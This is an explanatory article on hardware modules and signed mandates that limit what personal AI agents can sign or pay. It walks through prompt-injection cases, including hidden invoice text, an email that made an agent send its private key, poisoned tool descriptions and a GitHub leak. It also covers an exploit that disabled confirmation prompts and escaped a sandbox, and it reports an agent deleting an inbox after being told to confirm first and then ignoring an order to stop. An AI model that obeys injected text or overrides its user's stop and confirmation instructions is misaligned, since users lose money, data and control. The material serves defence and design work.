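# Hardware security modules that enforce limits on a personal AI agent

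## What the security module is and why it sits outside the agent

A personal AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions for one person, such as answering mail, booking travel or paying bills. *nanoMuse* (Liu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents an open-source agent of this kind and describes it as working on a person's accounts, devices and files for weeks, partly while the person is away. Meta released a personal agent called Muse in September 2026, and OpenAI and two smaller companies followed within three weeks.

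To act in someone's name, an agent needs that person's passwords, access tokens or signing keys. A hardware security module takes these out of the agent's hands. It is a small isolated component, held by the user, that stores the keys and uses them only for requests within limits the user has set. The agent can ask for a payment but cannot make one. (Banks and data centres use the same name for the rack-mounted machines that guard their own keys. A module for one person is closer to a bank card.)

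Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice for 180 euros from a supplier the user has paid before. The user has set a limit of 500 euros a day. The invoice contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the money to a different account. A person would miss it, but an agent that extracts the text from the file would not. Fraudsters already do something similar. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes fake invoices from October 2026 with invisible instructions for email agents.

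### Why the agent cannot guard itself

The agent works in a loop, which *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. A message or a scheduled trigger starts the loop. The software around the model, called the runtime, gathers the user's request, the chat history, stored memories and descriptions of the available tools into one list of messages and feeds it to the language model. The model outputs either an answer or a tool call, such as "open this attachment" or "make this transfer". The runtime executes the call, appends the result to the list and runs the model again, until the task is finished or the runtime reaches its step limit. In the invoice case, the list therefore comes to contain the user's request to pay, followed by everything in the file, including the white text.

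In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the fix for SQL injection has no equivalent for language models. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers prevent this by passing their own command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database never executes the contents. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, with no separate channel for instructions.

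Developers use special markers to show where the user's words and a tool's output begin, and they train models to give the user's words more authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal representation of text follows these markers. They put identical web text between different markers and trained small classifiers on the model's internal activations, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they marked text written in the style of the model's own reasoning as coming from the user. Despite the user markers, the classifiers for one open model gave this text, on average, an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning and 2% of being user text. The degree of confusion on this measure also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Over 1,000 attempts to make agents leak a secret, the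 attack worked 2% of the time where the confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) prove a limit on how accurately any detector can tell, from the model's internal representation of a piece of text, whether the text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best detector's error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie, from 0 if they coincide to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, the best detector is still wrong one time in twenty. The error is zero only if the separation is complete, and Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that it is incomplete in the model's deeper layers. The experiments by Ye and colleagues make the assumption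 look reasonable. Under that assumption, the result rules out a guarantee from inside the model. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, and it doesn't apply where a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

Attacks now succeed much less often than they did. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic recorded no successful attack on browser agents running its Opus 5 model in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. These rates may be low enough for an agent that only summarises news, but when agents make payments, an attacker can send the same invoice to all of them. If the 2% rate held for real invoices, and nobody knows whether it does, an attacker who made fifteen attempts on each of ten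 thousand agents would succeed against about two hundred.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, therefore argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforcing the limits outside the model. As a side benefit, a limit on payments works the same way whether the bad request comes from an attacker, a mistake or a model pursuing its own goals.

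### Keys, signatures and the chips that hold them

A private key is a long secret number. The signer combines it with a message to produce a signature, a short piece of data that anyone can check with the matching public key but nobody can feasibly forge without the private key. In practice, the signer signs a hash of the message, which is a fixed-length fingerprint that changes completely if even one digit of a payment amount changes. Suppose the user's bank pays any order that carries a valid signature from the user's key. The bank sees only the signature and can't tell whether the user, the agent or a thief had the order signed, so whoever controls the use of the key controls the account.

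Most agents today have credentials weaker than a signing key. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, notes that coding agents use whatever credentials they find on the developer's machine, and that many of these are bearer secrets, strings that work for anyone who has them, from any computer.

Several kinds of hardware can hold keys more safely:

- A secure element is a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and runs a small amount of code. Bank cards contain one.
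- A TPM (Trusted Platform Module) is a standard security chip in computers. It holds keys and records hashes of the software that the machine loads as it starts.
- A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of the main processor that hardware isolates from the operating system.

With any of these, the agent's host (the phone or computer it runs on) can obtain signatures without receiving the key. Sambrook and Sovio (2026) built such a system, described in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, and confirmed that it runs on a TPM. The host gets a handle, a number that refers to the key during one session and contains no part of it, so an attacker who copies the host's entire memory does not get the key.

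But the attacker may not need to steal the key if they can get the agent to use it. Sambrook and Sovio point out that a chip which signs every request from a valid session will also sign the request that the white text produced. The chip becomes a confused deputy, a component that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. Something therefore has to check each request before the chip signs it.

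### The reference monitor

Computer security has had an answer since *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. Anderson's panel worried about someone with a legitimate account who writes hostile programs. An agent that has just read the white text is in much the same position, because it already has legitimate access.

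The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device against a list of what that program may do. They pictured the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource and the permitted operations in the cells. In the invoice case the row is the agent, the column is the bank account, and the cell reads "pay known suppliers, up to 500 euros a day". (The cells in 1972 held simpler entries such as "read" and "write". A running total is an addition, and it obliges the monitor to remember things.)

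Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. It must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off. The system must always invoke it, because any program allowed to skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it meets the other two requirements.

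Ordinary systems fail the size requirement most clearly. The report gives the example of a Honeywell computer of the time, whose hardware confined each program to its own area of memory. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the whole operating system is treated as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test teams had broken into it repeatedly.

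Phone and laptop operating systems have grown much larger, which matters when they are part of the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the host's operating system in that base. A separate module with its own small program removes the host from the trusted computing base for one guarantee, that the module signs nothing beyond the user's limits. The host remains in the base for the privacy of the user's mail, which it still handles.

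Anderson also made clear that the concept assumes reliable identification of users, physical protection of the machine, secure communication with it and working hardware. A locked Air Force computer room provided much of this, but a device carried in a pocket has to get it some other way.

### Rules within the agent's reach

The easiest way to set a spending limit is to write it in the prompt, for example "never pay more than 500 euros a day". But the rule is then just one more piece of text in the model's input. Pirch and colleagues observe that later text can override such guidance, so the agent may still exceed the limit.

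A better place to enforce limits is the runtime, in ordinary code that the model's output cannot override. In nanoMuse, a component called the Sentinel checks every tool call in a fixed order: forbidden tools, the user's own rules, lists of actions to allow or ask about, whether the conversation has involved private data, and the risk of the tool. The model cannot edit the rules. This is a defence in the invoice case, because even if the white text fools the model, the Sentinel would still request approval before the transfer.

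When nanoMuse runs on one phone or computer, however, nothing isolates the Sentinel from the agent it checks, so the user's real credentials have to be stored somewhere the agent might reach. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness: "A policy boundary is not a privilege boundary." If malware takes over the device, or the agent finds a bug that lets it run code with the Sentinel's permissions, the attacker can ignore the rules and use the credentials directly. The problem is common. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents and found that all of them enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they process incoming text. Ganesan lists such "in-agent controls" among the recurring causes of credential theft, because content that subverts the agent can also subvert its safeguards.

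Meta's Muse instead places the privilege boundary in Meta's cloud, so the user has to trust Meta to enforce it. According to Liu and colleagues, who draw on Meta's own documents, the agent holds only stand-in tokens, and a permission service outside the agent's container swaps in the real credentials after approval.

The research designs are partial solutions. Ganesan's authenticator, which he has not yet fully built, runs as a separate service on the user's machine and keeps its keys in secure hardware. Sambrook and Sovio put the key in a chip and check requests in software in front of it. Neither design is meant to stop an attacker who controls the operating system's kernel, its most privileged part. The chip would still keep such an attacker from copying the key, but it would not protect the rules. For the 500 euro limit to hold on a compromised host, the code that checks it has to run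 in the module with the key.

### The parts of the module

The module has only a few parts. A key store holds the private keys and never releases them. A rule checker compares each request with the policy, the rules the user set in advance. Counters record what the module has already approved, and they must survive a loss of power, or an attacker could reset the day's spending by removing the battery. A small display and a button, both wired to the module and not to the host, let the user see a request and approve it. The link to the host, over USB or a short-range radio, should accept only a payee's account number, an amount and a currency in a fixed format, with no free text. The module contains no language model, so it cannot be manipulated by instructions in the white text.

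None of these parts is new. Chip cards have stored keys for decades, and some bank cards also count what their holders spend while the terminal is offline. Hardware wallets, pocket devices that hold the keys to cryptocurrency, added a screen and a button so that a hacked computer could not change the recipient without the user noticing. Passkeys, which replace passwords on websites, give each site its own key. The browser, not the user, determines which site a key may serve, so a fake site gets nothing useful. Passkeys also require a touch or a similar gesture from a person at every use, as Ganesan notes, so an agent cannot operate them alone. A module for agents has to sign routine requests with nobody present, so its security depends far more on the rule checker than that of a wallet or a passkey does.

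In the honest version of the example, the agent sends the module a request to pay 180 euros to the supplier's account. The account is on the user's list, and the module has approved nothing else that day. The module adds 180 to its counter before it signs, because if it signed first, an attacker could cut the power before the counter changed and get a second signature against the same allowance.

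If the agent follows the white text and requests 180 euros for the other account, the module either refuses, or shows the number on its display and waits for the user to press the button, because that account is not on the list. If the user had set only the daily limit and no list of payees, the module would have signed, and the attacker could have taken the remaining 320 euros the same afternoon. A limit of 500 euros a day permits a loss of 15,000 euros over thirty days if nobody checks the account.

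White text that kept the same supplier and changed only the amount, to 480 euros, would get past the module. The module would sign the payment because the payee is on the list and the amount is under the limit. It doesn't receive the invoice, so it can't check the amount against it.

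## Which attackers and failures the module is meant to withstand

The inflated payment of 480 euros is an example of misusing a key within the rules. Three other kinds of harm are possible. An attacker may steal the key and then sign anything from any computer for as long as the bank accepts the key. An attacker may misuse the key outside the rules, for example by paying an account that isn't on the user's list. Private data may also leak, often without the use of a key.

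The table compares these harms across the adversaries a personal agent faces, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. One of these adversaries, an agent that exceeds its instructions, is a failure that involves no attacker. The entries assume an ideal module, which is a separate device without bugs that holds every signing key the agent uses, has its own display and enforces sensible rules. "Bounded" means the harm can happen, but only up to the user's limits.

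| Adversary | Key theft | Misuse within the rules | Misuse outside the rules | Disclosure of private data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text the agent reads | Stopped | Bounded | Stopped | Partly stopped |
| Malicious tool or add-on | Stopped | Bounded | Stopped | Partly stopped; not if it runs code |
| Malware with the user's privileges | Stopped | Bounded | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Compromised operating system kernel | Stopped | Bounded | Stopped | Not stopped |
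| Compromised model or agent provider | Stopped | Bounded | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Agent that exceeds its instructions | Stopped | Bounded | Stopped | Partly stopped |
| Thief with the host and the module | Stopped, barring a physical attack on the chip | Bounded, until the user cancels the key | Stopped, if approval needs a PIN | Depends on the host's lock |
| The module's maker | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

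The first six rows have the same entries in the first three columns because an ideal module trusts nothing on the host, so it treats a request the same way whoever composed it. The adversaries in these rows differ in what they can do without the module and how long they can keep doing it.

### Text the agent reads

The weakest attacker controls only some of the text the agent will read in an email, a web page or a calendar invitation. According to Apple's *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, such an attacker may want sensitive data, money, access to the microphone or camera, or control of a physical device. Apple distinguishes prompt injections that change the details of an action the user wanted, such as the account number on a payment, from those that change the action itself. In the second case, a request to summarise an email might end with the agent opening a web address that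 contains the email's text. A payment module can catch a changed account number but can't detect that the agent opened a web address.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes documents that corrupt an agent's long-term memory during a routine search and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

The most frequently cited case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and became popular in January 2026 under the name Clawdbot. Matvey Kukuy, who heads the agent security company Archestra AI, sent an email containing a prompt injection to an inbox the agent could read, then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent sent back a private key from the machine. In a 27 January post quoted by ForkLog, Kukuy said this "took 5 minutes". Sambrook and Sovio describe a production framework that lost its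 private keys to an email in under five minutes. They appear to mean this demonstration, which had no victim. If a module had held the key, the agent would have had no key file to send.

Attacks of this kind have become much harder against the best models. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to extract a secret by email from an OpenClaw agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded, as Willison (2026) reported in June. The attempts were not a random sample of possible attacks, since a criminal with a good technique has little reason to reveal it in a public challenge. The true success rate could therefore be higher than about 0.05%, the upper limit that a random sample of this size would give with 95% confidence. The agent's prompt also told it not to reveal credentials or run commands in response to anything in an email. Attacks occasionally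 succeeded even against the newer Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test described earlier.

Other results are worse. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June on tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by the security firm Varonis. GPT-5.4 was more cautious about sending data to outside sites without confirmation, but social pretexts, in which the attacker gives a plausible reason for the request, worked on both models. When Sambrook and Sovio attacked three open models without any defence, they succeeded in 14.6% to 22.9% of trials. (Their system prompt told the models to follow all instructions, which inflates the figures.) Against a fourth model, Minimax-M27, they succeeded once in 48 trials. For one of the three, gpt-oss-120b, the success rate was 21.7% through one hosting service and 14.6% through another. A user may switch models or hosts without thinking about security, and the limit on payments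 should hold regardless.

Benchmarks may also understate the problem for an agent that pays bills. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 37 papers on attacks and found that 14 used automated search to find wording that works, while researchers still test defences mainly against handwritten attacks. Most benchmarks also use tasks that the user's prompt specifies completely, so a defence can score well by making the agent ignore whatever it reads. An agent paying an invoice needs the amount and account number from it, and a forger can print the wrong ones without injecting any instruction for a filter to detect.

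### Tools and add-ons

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which a server describes its tools and the agent calls them. In tool poisoning, an attacker who controls a server hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent reads the descriptions before it does any work, so the attacker doesn't need it to open a malicious document. Sambrook and Sovio report that the MCPTox benchmark found an average attack success rate of 36.5% across 20 agents, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's older o1-mini. When they ran the benchmark's attacks on three open models, the success rates ranged from 36.7% to 48.3%.

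Approving a tool once gives little protection. Sambrook and Sovio cite a 2025 flaw in the code editor Cursor, which kept trusting an MCP configuration by its name after the user had approved it. An attacker could later change the command behind that name without triggering another approval prompt.

A poisoned description is only text, and the module handles the resulting request like any other. But many add-ons also contain code. Kaspersky's *Don’t get pinched* reports that more than 230 malicious OpenClaw "skills", packages that teach the agent a new task, appeared between 27 January and 1 February 2026, and that users downloaded them thousands of times. The skills were presented as trading bots and financial assistants and led people to install a helper called AuthTool, which stole browser passwords, cloud credentials and seed phrases, the lists of words from which anyone can rebuild a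 cryptocurrency wallet's keys. A module would have protected the keys stored inside it, but not a seed phrase that the user had also saved on the computer.

In February 2026, MITRE, a US research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, assessed the evidence of attacks on OpenClaw (MITRE, 2026). It found that real attackers had used malicious skills and had extracted data through the agent's own tools. For most other techniques, it recorded only demonstrations.

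depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) shows how an attacker can use a web link to take control of the host without any add-on. OpenClaw's control page accepted a server address from a link and immediately connected to that server, sending its authentication token. The malicious page then used the victim's browser to reach the agent, which ran on the same computer and did not check which site a connection came from. With the stolen token, the attacker turned off the prompts that asked the user to confirm dangerous commands, moved the agent's commands out of their sandbox and ran a command on the host. The attack took milliseconds after a single visit to the page.

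*CVE-2026-25253* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity of 8.8 out of 10 and lists versions before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable. On 3 February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of a proof of concept but listed no active exploitation, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026).

The attacker could turn off the confirmation prompts because the interface that controlled the agent also controlled its safeguards. This arrangement violates Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. A module can meet the requirement by accepting new rules only after the user confirms them using the module's own display and button.

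### Malware and the kernel

Malware with the user's privileges can read the user's files and start programs, but it can't alter the operating system. Much of it just collects credentials. The security firm Hudson Rock found an infection in which such a program copied a victim's OpenClaw files. The firm's technology chief told The Hacker News (2026) in February that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf stealer that dates from 2018. The program chose files by their extensions and folder names and wasn't looking for AI agents in particular. It took the token for the agent's gateway, the private key with which the device signs messages, and the agent's memory files. A module would have protected the private key but not the memory files, which probably held daily logs and private messages.

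The largest figures come from attacks on software developers. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a JavaScript build tool with about six million installs a week. Choda recounts that the malware searched developers' machines for secrets and prompted AI tools it found there, including Claude and Gemini, to help. GitGuardian, a company that tracks leaked secrets, counted 2,349 stolen credentials from 1,079 developer systems. Choda describes the 1,079 as repositories to which the malware uploaded what it found, so the number of machines may be approximate. More than 1,100 of the credentials still worked. The attackers used stolen credentials to make 10,767 private repositories public, which exposed another 82,901 secrets.

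Shai-Hulud, a worm active in 2025 and 2026, stole developers' publishing tokens and used them to put copies of itself into packages that the victims maintained, according to Ganesan. The attackers also made victims' private repositories public, as Datadog Security Labs describes. Ganesan judges that his authenticator would have blocked both the Nx malware and the worm, because the malware would have found no credentials on disk and the worm would have needed a person's approval for each release. He bases this on the design rather than a test, but the claim about the Nx malware is hard to dispute, since a program that copies files can't copy a key that isn't stored in a file.

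Malware that stays on the machine can also ask the module for signatures. The module receives requests over the USB link and can't reliably identify which program sent them. Ganesan's authenticator signs only for processes that it launched itself, but he notes that most desktop operating systems can't attest which process made a request. It is safer to assume that malware can request anything the agent can.

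An attacker who controls the kernel also controls what the user sees and types on the host. They can show a payment of 180 euros on the screen while sending the module a request for 480, delete the bank's warning emails, and use up the daily limit every day. They can also stop all payments by blocking the link to the module, which no module can prevent. They still cannot access the key, the rules or the counters.

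Agents have made administrator-level access by attackers a more likely danger for private individuals. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that in January 2026 the penetration tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. Such a panel gave access to the agent's stored credentials and, according to MITRE, to root (the administrator's account) inside the container in which the agent ran. To reach the host's kernel, an attacker would then have to escape the container, unless the user had never set one up.

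### Providers, and agents that exceed their instructions

Whoever runs the model receives everything the agent sends to it and controls every reply. An intruder at the provider could therefore make all its customers' agents send requests at once. If ten thousand users had each set a limit of 500 euros a day and no list of payees, the intruder could take five million euros a day. With lists, the money could go only to people and companies that the users already pay, so the intruder would have much less to gain.

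A compromised vendor can also deliver malware. On 28 January 2026 an attacker opened a public bug report in the repository of the coding assistant Cline, with an instruction in the title. Cline used an AI model to sort new reports, and the model followed the instruction. According to Krebs on Security, the attacker then exploited several more flaws to get a malicious package into an official release, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A user's module would withstand such a release if its updates came from someone other than the agent's vendor. If that vendor also writes the module's firmware, a single break-in can compromise both the agent and the module.

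In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted much of the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. No attacker was involved. Krebs on Security reports that she ordered it to stop from her phone, but it did not, and she had to run to her computer.

A module might not have helped her. Mail services generally don't ask for a fresh signature before each deletion, so an agent that has logged in can go on deleting until its session ends. A stop button on the module would block new signatures but not end the session. To prevent the loss, the module would have had to withhold any login that permits deletion, and few mail services make that possible. Payments are easier to control because each one needs its own signature. But an agent that paid the 180 euro invoice twice by mistake would spend 360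 euros and stay within the limit.

### The thief and the maker

A thief who takes only the phone or laptop has to get past its lock screen. Apple warns developers that an agent may respond even while the device is locked, and advises them to require unlocking before risky actions.

A thief who also takes the module can do more with it than with a stolen hardware wallet, because the module signs routine requests with nobody present. A PIN can protect changes to the rules and the approval of unusual payments, but it can't protect payments within the rules without stopping the agent whenever the user is away. The thief can keep making those payments until the user has the bank cancel the key. A list of allowed payees helps more here than a low limit, because few thieves gain anything by paying the user's bills. The module could also ask for the PIN once a day, which would limit the thief to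 a day's allowance, but the agent would stop whenever the user forgot to enter it.

The module's maker is the strongest adversary, since it writes the firmware and signs the updates. A dishonest maker, or an intruder who has stolen its signing key, could issue an update that ignores the user's rules, or build modules whose keys it can predict. With those keys it could also log in to the user's accounts and read their contents. Attestation (signed evidence from hardware about where a key is held or which code is running) does not protect against this, because the maker controls the keys that sign the evidence. Ganesan acknowledges that trust in his design ultimately rests on hardware and cloud vendors. A user could depend less on any one maker by having the bank require signatures from two devices by different makers, but would have to carry both.

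### Data that leaves through permitted channels

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a leak that required no stolen key. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones, and connected it through MCP to Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus. They then posted an issue in the public repository, as any stranger could, with instructions hidden in a request for information about the author. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the private repositories and published information from them in a public pull request (a proposed code change). This included the name of a private project, the user's salary and the user's plan to move to South America.

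The access token stayed where it was stored, and it permitted each of these steps. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm every tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop watching the calls.

Ganesan expects his design to contain this attack through a mandate, a statement signed by the user that limits what an agent's credential may do, where, and until when. The mandate would name the repositories that the agent may use. This works if the private repositories are not on the list, but a user who wants help with both public and private repositories has to list both. Invariant Labs proposes limiting the agent to one repository per session. A module could enforce this limit only if every read from GitHub needed the module's signature, and it would then have to handle a steady stream of requests instead of a few payments a day.

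GitHub later added a check that scans tool calls on public repositories for credentials such as access tokens (GitHub, August 2025). The check cannot identify a salary as private.

Simon Willison calls the underlying problem the "lethal trifecta". An agent that can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate externally is vulnerable to data theft. An assistant that answers mail needs all three abilities. The module can restrict only the communication, and only when sending requires one of the module's keys. In a test that Kaspersky describes, William Peltomäki emailed himself instructions that made OpenClaw forward a "victim's" emails to an "attacker" without asking for confirmation. A module that held the mail credentials and allowed messages only to known contacts could have stopped this, if the mail service checked the module's signature on every message. But the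 attacker could then email the agent instructions to open a web address containing the private text, which requires no credentials. The table therefore lists an attacker who controls only text as "partly stopped". It lists malware as "not stopped" because malware can read the files and send them off without involving the agent.

### What the published designs assume

In two of the most detailed designs, Sambrook and Sovio treat the agent as untrusted because an attacker may have manipulated it, it may invent actions that nobody requested, or its host may have forged the session. They consider attacks through documents and tool descriptions. They exclude a compromised kernel, physical attacks on the chip and attacks that measure how long its operations take.

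Ganesan considers four adversaries: someone who controls text the agent reads, malicious code with the user's privileges, an attacker who runs servers the agent might contact, and someone who has altered a cloud agent's software image. He excludes attackers with administrator or kernel access to the user's machine, physical attacks, a compromised identity provider (the service that verifies a user's login), and a person who knowingly approves something harmful. Apple concentrates on an outside attacker who injects text. Its confirmation prompts appear on the same device as the agent, so they also rely on an intact operating system.

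All three designs check requests in software on the host, at least when the agent runs on the user's machine. A separate module doesn't depend on the host's kernel for these checks, but it has less information. Ganesan's authenticator identifies the website the agent is using from the live network connection, which the software around the model reports to it. A module at the end of a USB cable would have to trust the host to identify the website. This hardly matters for a payment, because the account number is part of the message that the module signs and the bank acts on. The risk is much greater with a website login, since a compromised host can request a login that the rules permit and the attacker can then use the open session for actions that never pass through the module.

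## Holding the credentials so that actions must pass through the module

A module controls an action only if the action requires a signature from a key inside the module. Suppose the user's bank pays only orders signed with that key. The module generates the key and gives out only the public half, which the user registers with the bank. The host gets a handle for requesting signatures. Because no copy of the private key exists outside the module, every payment order has to go through the module, which can refuse to sign it.

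Whether payments must pass through the module depends on the bank as well as the chip. If the bank also pays when someone logs in with a password and a text-message code, an attacker on the host will use those to bypass the module. The module's signature must also cover the payment itself, not just the login, and the module must check each payment before signing it.

### Tokens that work for anyone

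Most services that agents use issue API keys or access tokens instead of requiring signatures. These are bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them. In *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post for NIST, the US standards agency, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that API keys also give broad access to a service, with no way to limit what an agent does there.

Agents' tools rely heavily on these secrets. In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) examined 5,205 code repositories for MCP servers and found that about 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% relied on long-lived static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password.

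These figures are rough. Skverer had a language model classify the repositories' README files, and it found that about 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real server. It couldn't determine the credential type for 26.4% of servers. In the unlikely case that all of those used OAuth, the OAuth share would be about 35% instead of 8.5%. The sample also favours popular projects and dates from October 2025.

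One reason for the static keys is that many services don't support OAuth, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025). The security firm found that even the official MCP servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab took long-lived credentials from settings that often come from configuration files. People publish such files by mistake. Ganesan cites a GitGuardian survey that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, 2,117 of them valid.

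An extension to OAuth called DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) makes a stolen token useless on its own. The program that will use the token creates a key pair, and the service ties the token to the public key. The program must then send a new signature made with the private key with each request. If the module holds that key, the program has to get a signature from the module for every request.

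But a DPoP signature covers only the type of request and the web address it goes to, not the contents. In the invoice case, the module's signature on a payment order to this bank would be valid for either 180 euros or 480, so something else has to fix the amount.

### How the Agent Authenticator works

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, published in November 2026, combines key-bound tokens with limits that the user signs. It exists only as a design, with no performance or usability measurements and only an informal argument for its security. Ganesan plans to model the protocol in a verification tool such as Tamarin, which could reveal attacks he has missed.

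The authenticator runs on the host, but a user-held module could follow most of the same steps.

The authenticator creates a separate key for each agent at each service, so the bank key doesn't work at GitHub. The runtime, not the model, supplies the service's web address. The white text might persuade the model to visit a fake bank site, but the authenticator has no key for that site's address.

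To register an agent, the bank sends a random number. The authenticator creates a key pair in the secure hardware and returns the public key with an attestation that incorporates the number, so nobody can reuse an old attestation. The authenticator then drafts a mandate and shows it to the user in plain language, on the computer or a phone. The user signs a hash of the mandate with an ordinary passkey. The bank checks all of this and stores the agent's public key as a separate credential, which the user can cancel without losing their own login.

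The mandate contains:

- a fingerprint of the agent's public key
- the authenticator that holds the key, and the minimum level of protection it must provide
- the services where the agent may use its authority
- the actions it may take
- the actions that need fresh approval from a person
- whether it may delegate to other agents
- an expiry date

The user in the invoice case might permit payments to known suppliers until the end of the month and require fresh approval for any new payee. Ganesan writes the permitted actions in an OAuth format called Rich Authorization Requests, which can express a payee and an amount. There is no separate field for a running total, so a limit of 500 euros a day would have to go into the permitted actions, and either the bank or the authenticator would have to keep count.

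When the agent tries to pay the invoice, the authenticator checks that the mandate permits this service and this action, that it hasn't expired, and that the key is still protected well enough. It then signs a structure called AgentData. This contains the service's identifier and web address, a fresh random challenge from the bank, the credential's identifier, a hash of the mandate, the level of protection, a counter that rises with every signature, and the action itself. Two flags show whether the action is within the mandate and whether a person approved it. For an approved action, the authenticator attaches a passkey signature over the hash of this AgentData, so an attacker can't reuse the approval for a different payment.

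The bank then makes nine checks, in this order:

1. The credential exists and nobody has revoked it.
2. The identifier and web address are the bank's own.
3. The challenge is fresh and unused.
4. The signature is valid.
5. The counter has risen since the last request. If it hasn't, someone may have cloned the key, and the bank revokes the credential.
6. The hash matches the registered mandate, which hasn't expired.
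7. The mandate permits the action.
8. The level of protection satisfies both the mandate and the bank's own rules.
9. If the action needs a person's approval, the request includes a valid approval of exactly this action.

If the policy and cryptographic checks pass, the bank issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key through DPoP. The bank could leave the policy checks to an identity provider, but it must always do the cryptographic checks itself.

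The bank's check against the mandate would matter most if the host were compromised. An attacker with administrator access, a case that Ganesan excludes, could probably get the chip to sign a payment to a new account. But the bank would reject the payment because the mandate on file doesn't permit it. The attacker would instead have to trick the user into signing a new mandate. The check therefore gives the user some of the protection of a separate module without needing one, though only at services willing to store and interpret mandates.

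The access token's scope also affects how much an attacker can do with it. A token for one payment of 180 euros to one account is of little use to an attacker. If the token allows any payment for ten minutes, malware on the host can change the amount after the checks, because the DPoP signature doesn't cover the amount.

### Delegation and revocation

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent if its mandate allows this. The second agent gets its own key and its own mandate. The new mandate can't add services or actions, expire later than the first, or accept weaker protection. Ganesan handles a move from laptop to cloud in the same way, giving the agent in the cloud a new key while the laptop's key stays on the laptop.

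Authority therefore can't grow as it passes from agent to agent, but this rule doesn't make agents share a budget. An agent with permission to spend 500 euros a day could give the same permission to ten others. Each of the ten mandates would be a valid subset of the original, but together the ten agents could spend 5,000 euros a day unless someone tracked their combined spending.

A credential ends when its mandate expires, an administrator cancels it, the user's session at the identity provider ends, a repeated attestation fails or the authenticator's records show a break. The authenticator also destroys the corresponding keys when it receives a revocation from the identity provider. A thief can keep a stolen module offline so that the revocation never arrives. The user therefore also has to cancel the credential at the bank, which will then refuse it at the first check.

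### Proving that a key is in a chip

A public key looks the same whether its private half is in a chip or in a file on the desktop. Attestation lets the bank tell the difference. The chip's maker puts an attestation key into each chip and signs a certificate for it. When the chip generates a new key, it uses the attestation key to sign a statement that the new key originated inside the chip and can't leave it. The bank verifies the statement and traces the certificate back to the maker. Malware that creates a key in software can't produce this statement.

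Each hardware platform formats this evidence differently. Ganesan proposes that the authenticator translate the evidence into one of four assurance levels, which a separate verifier confirms.

| Level | Where the key is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | In software | An ordinary key file |
| AL1 | In the platform's key store, without hardware isolation | A cloud workload identity also counts as AL1 |
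| AL2 | In dedicated secure hardware, while the host's software is not isolated | TPM 2.0, Apple's Secure Enclave, Android StrongBox |
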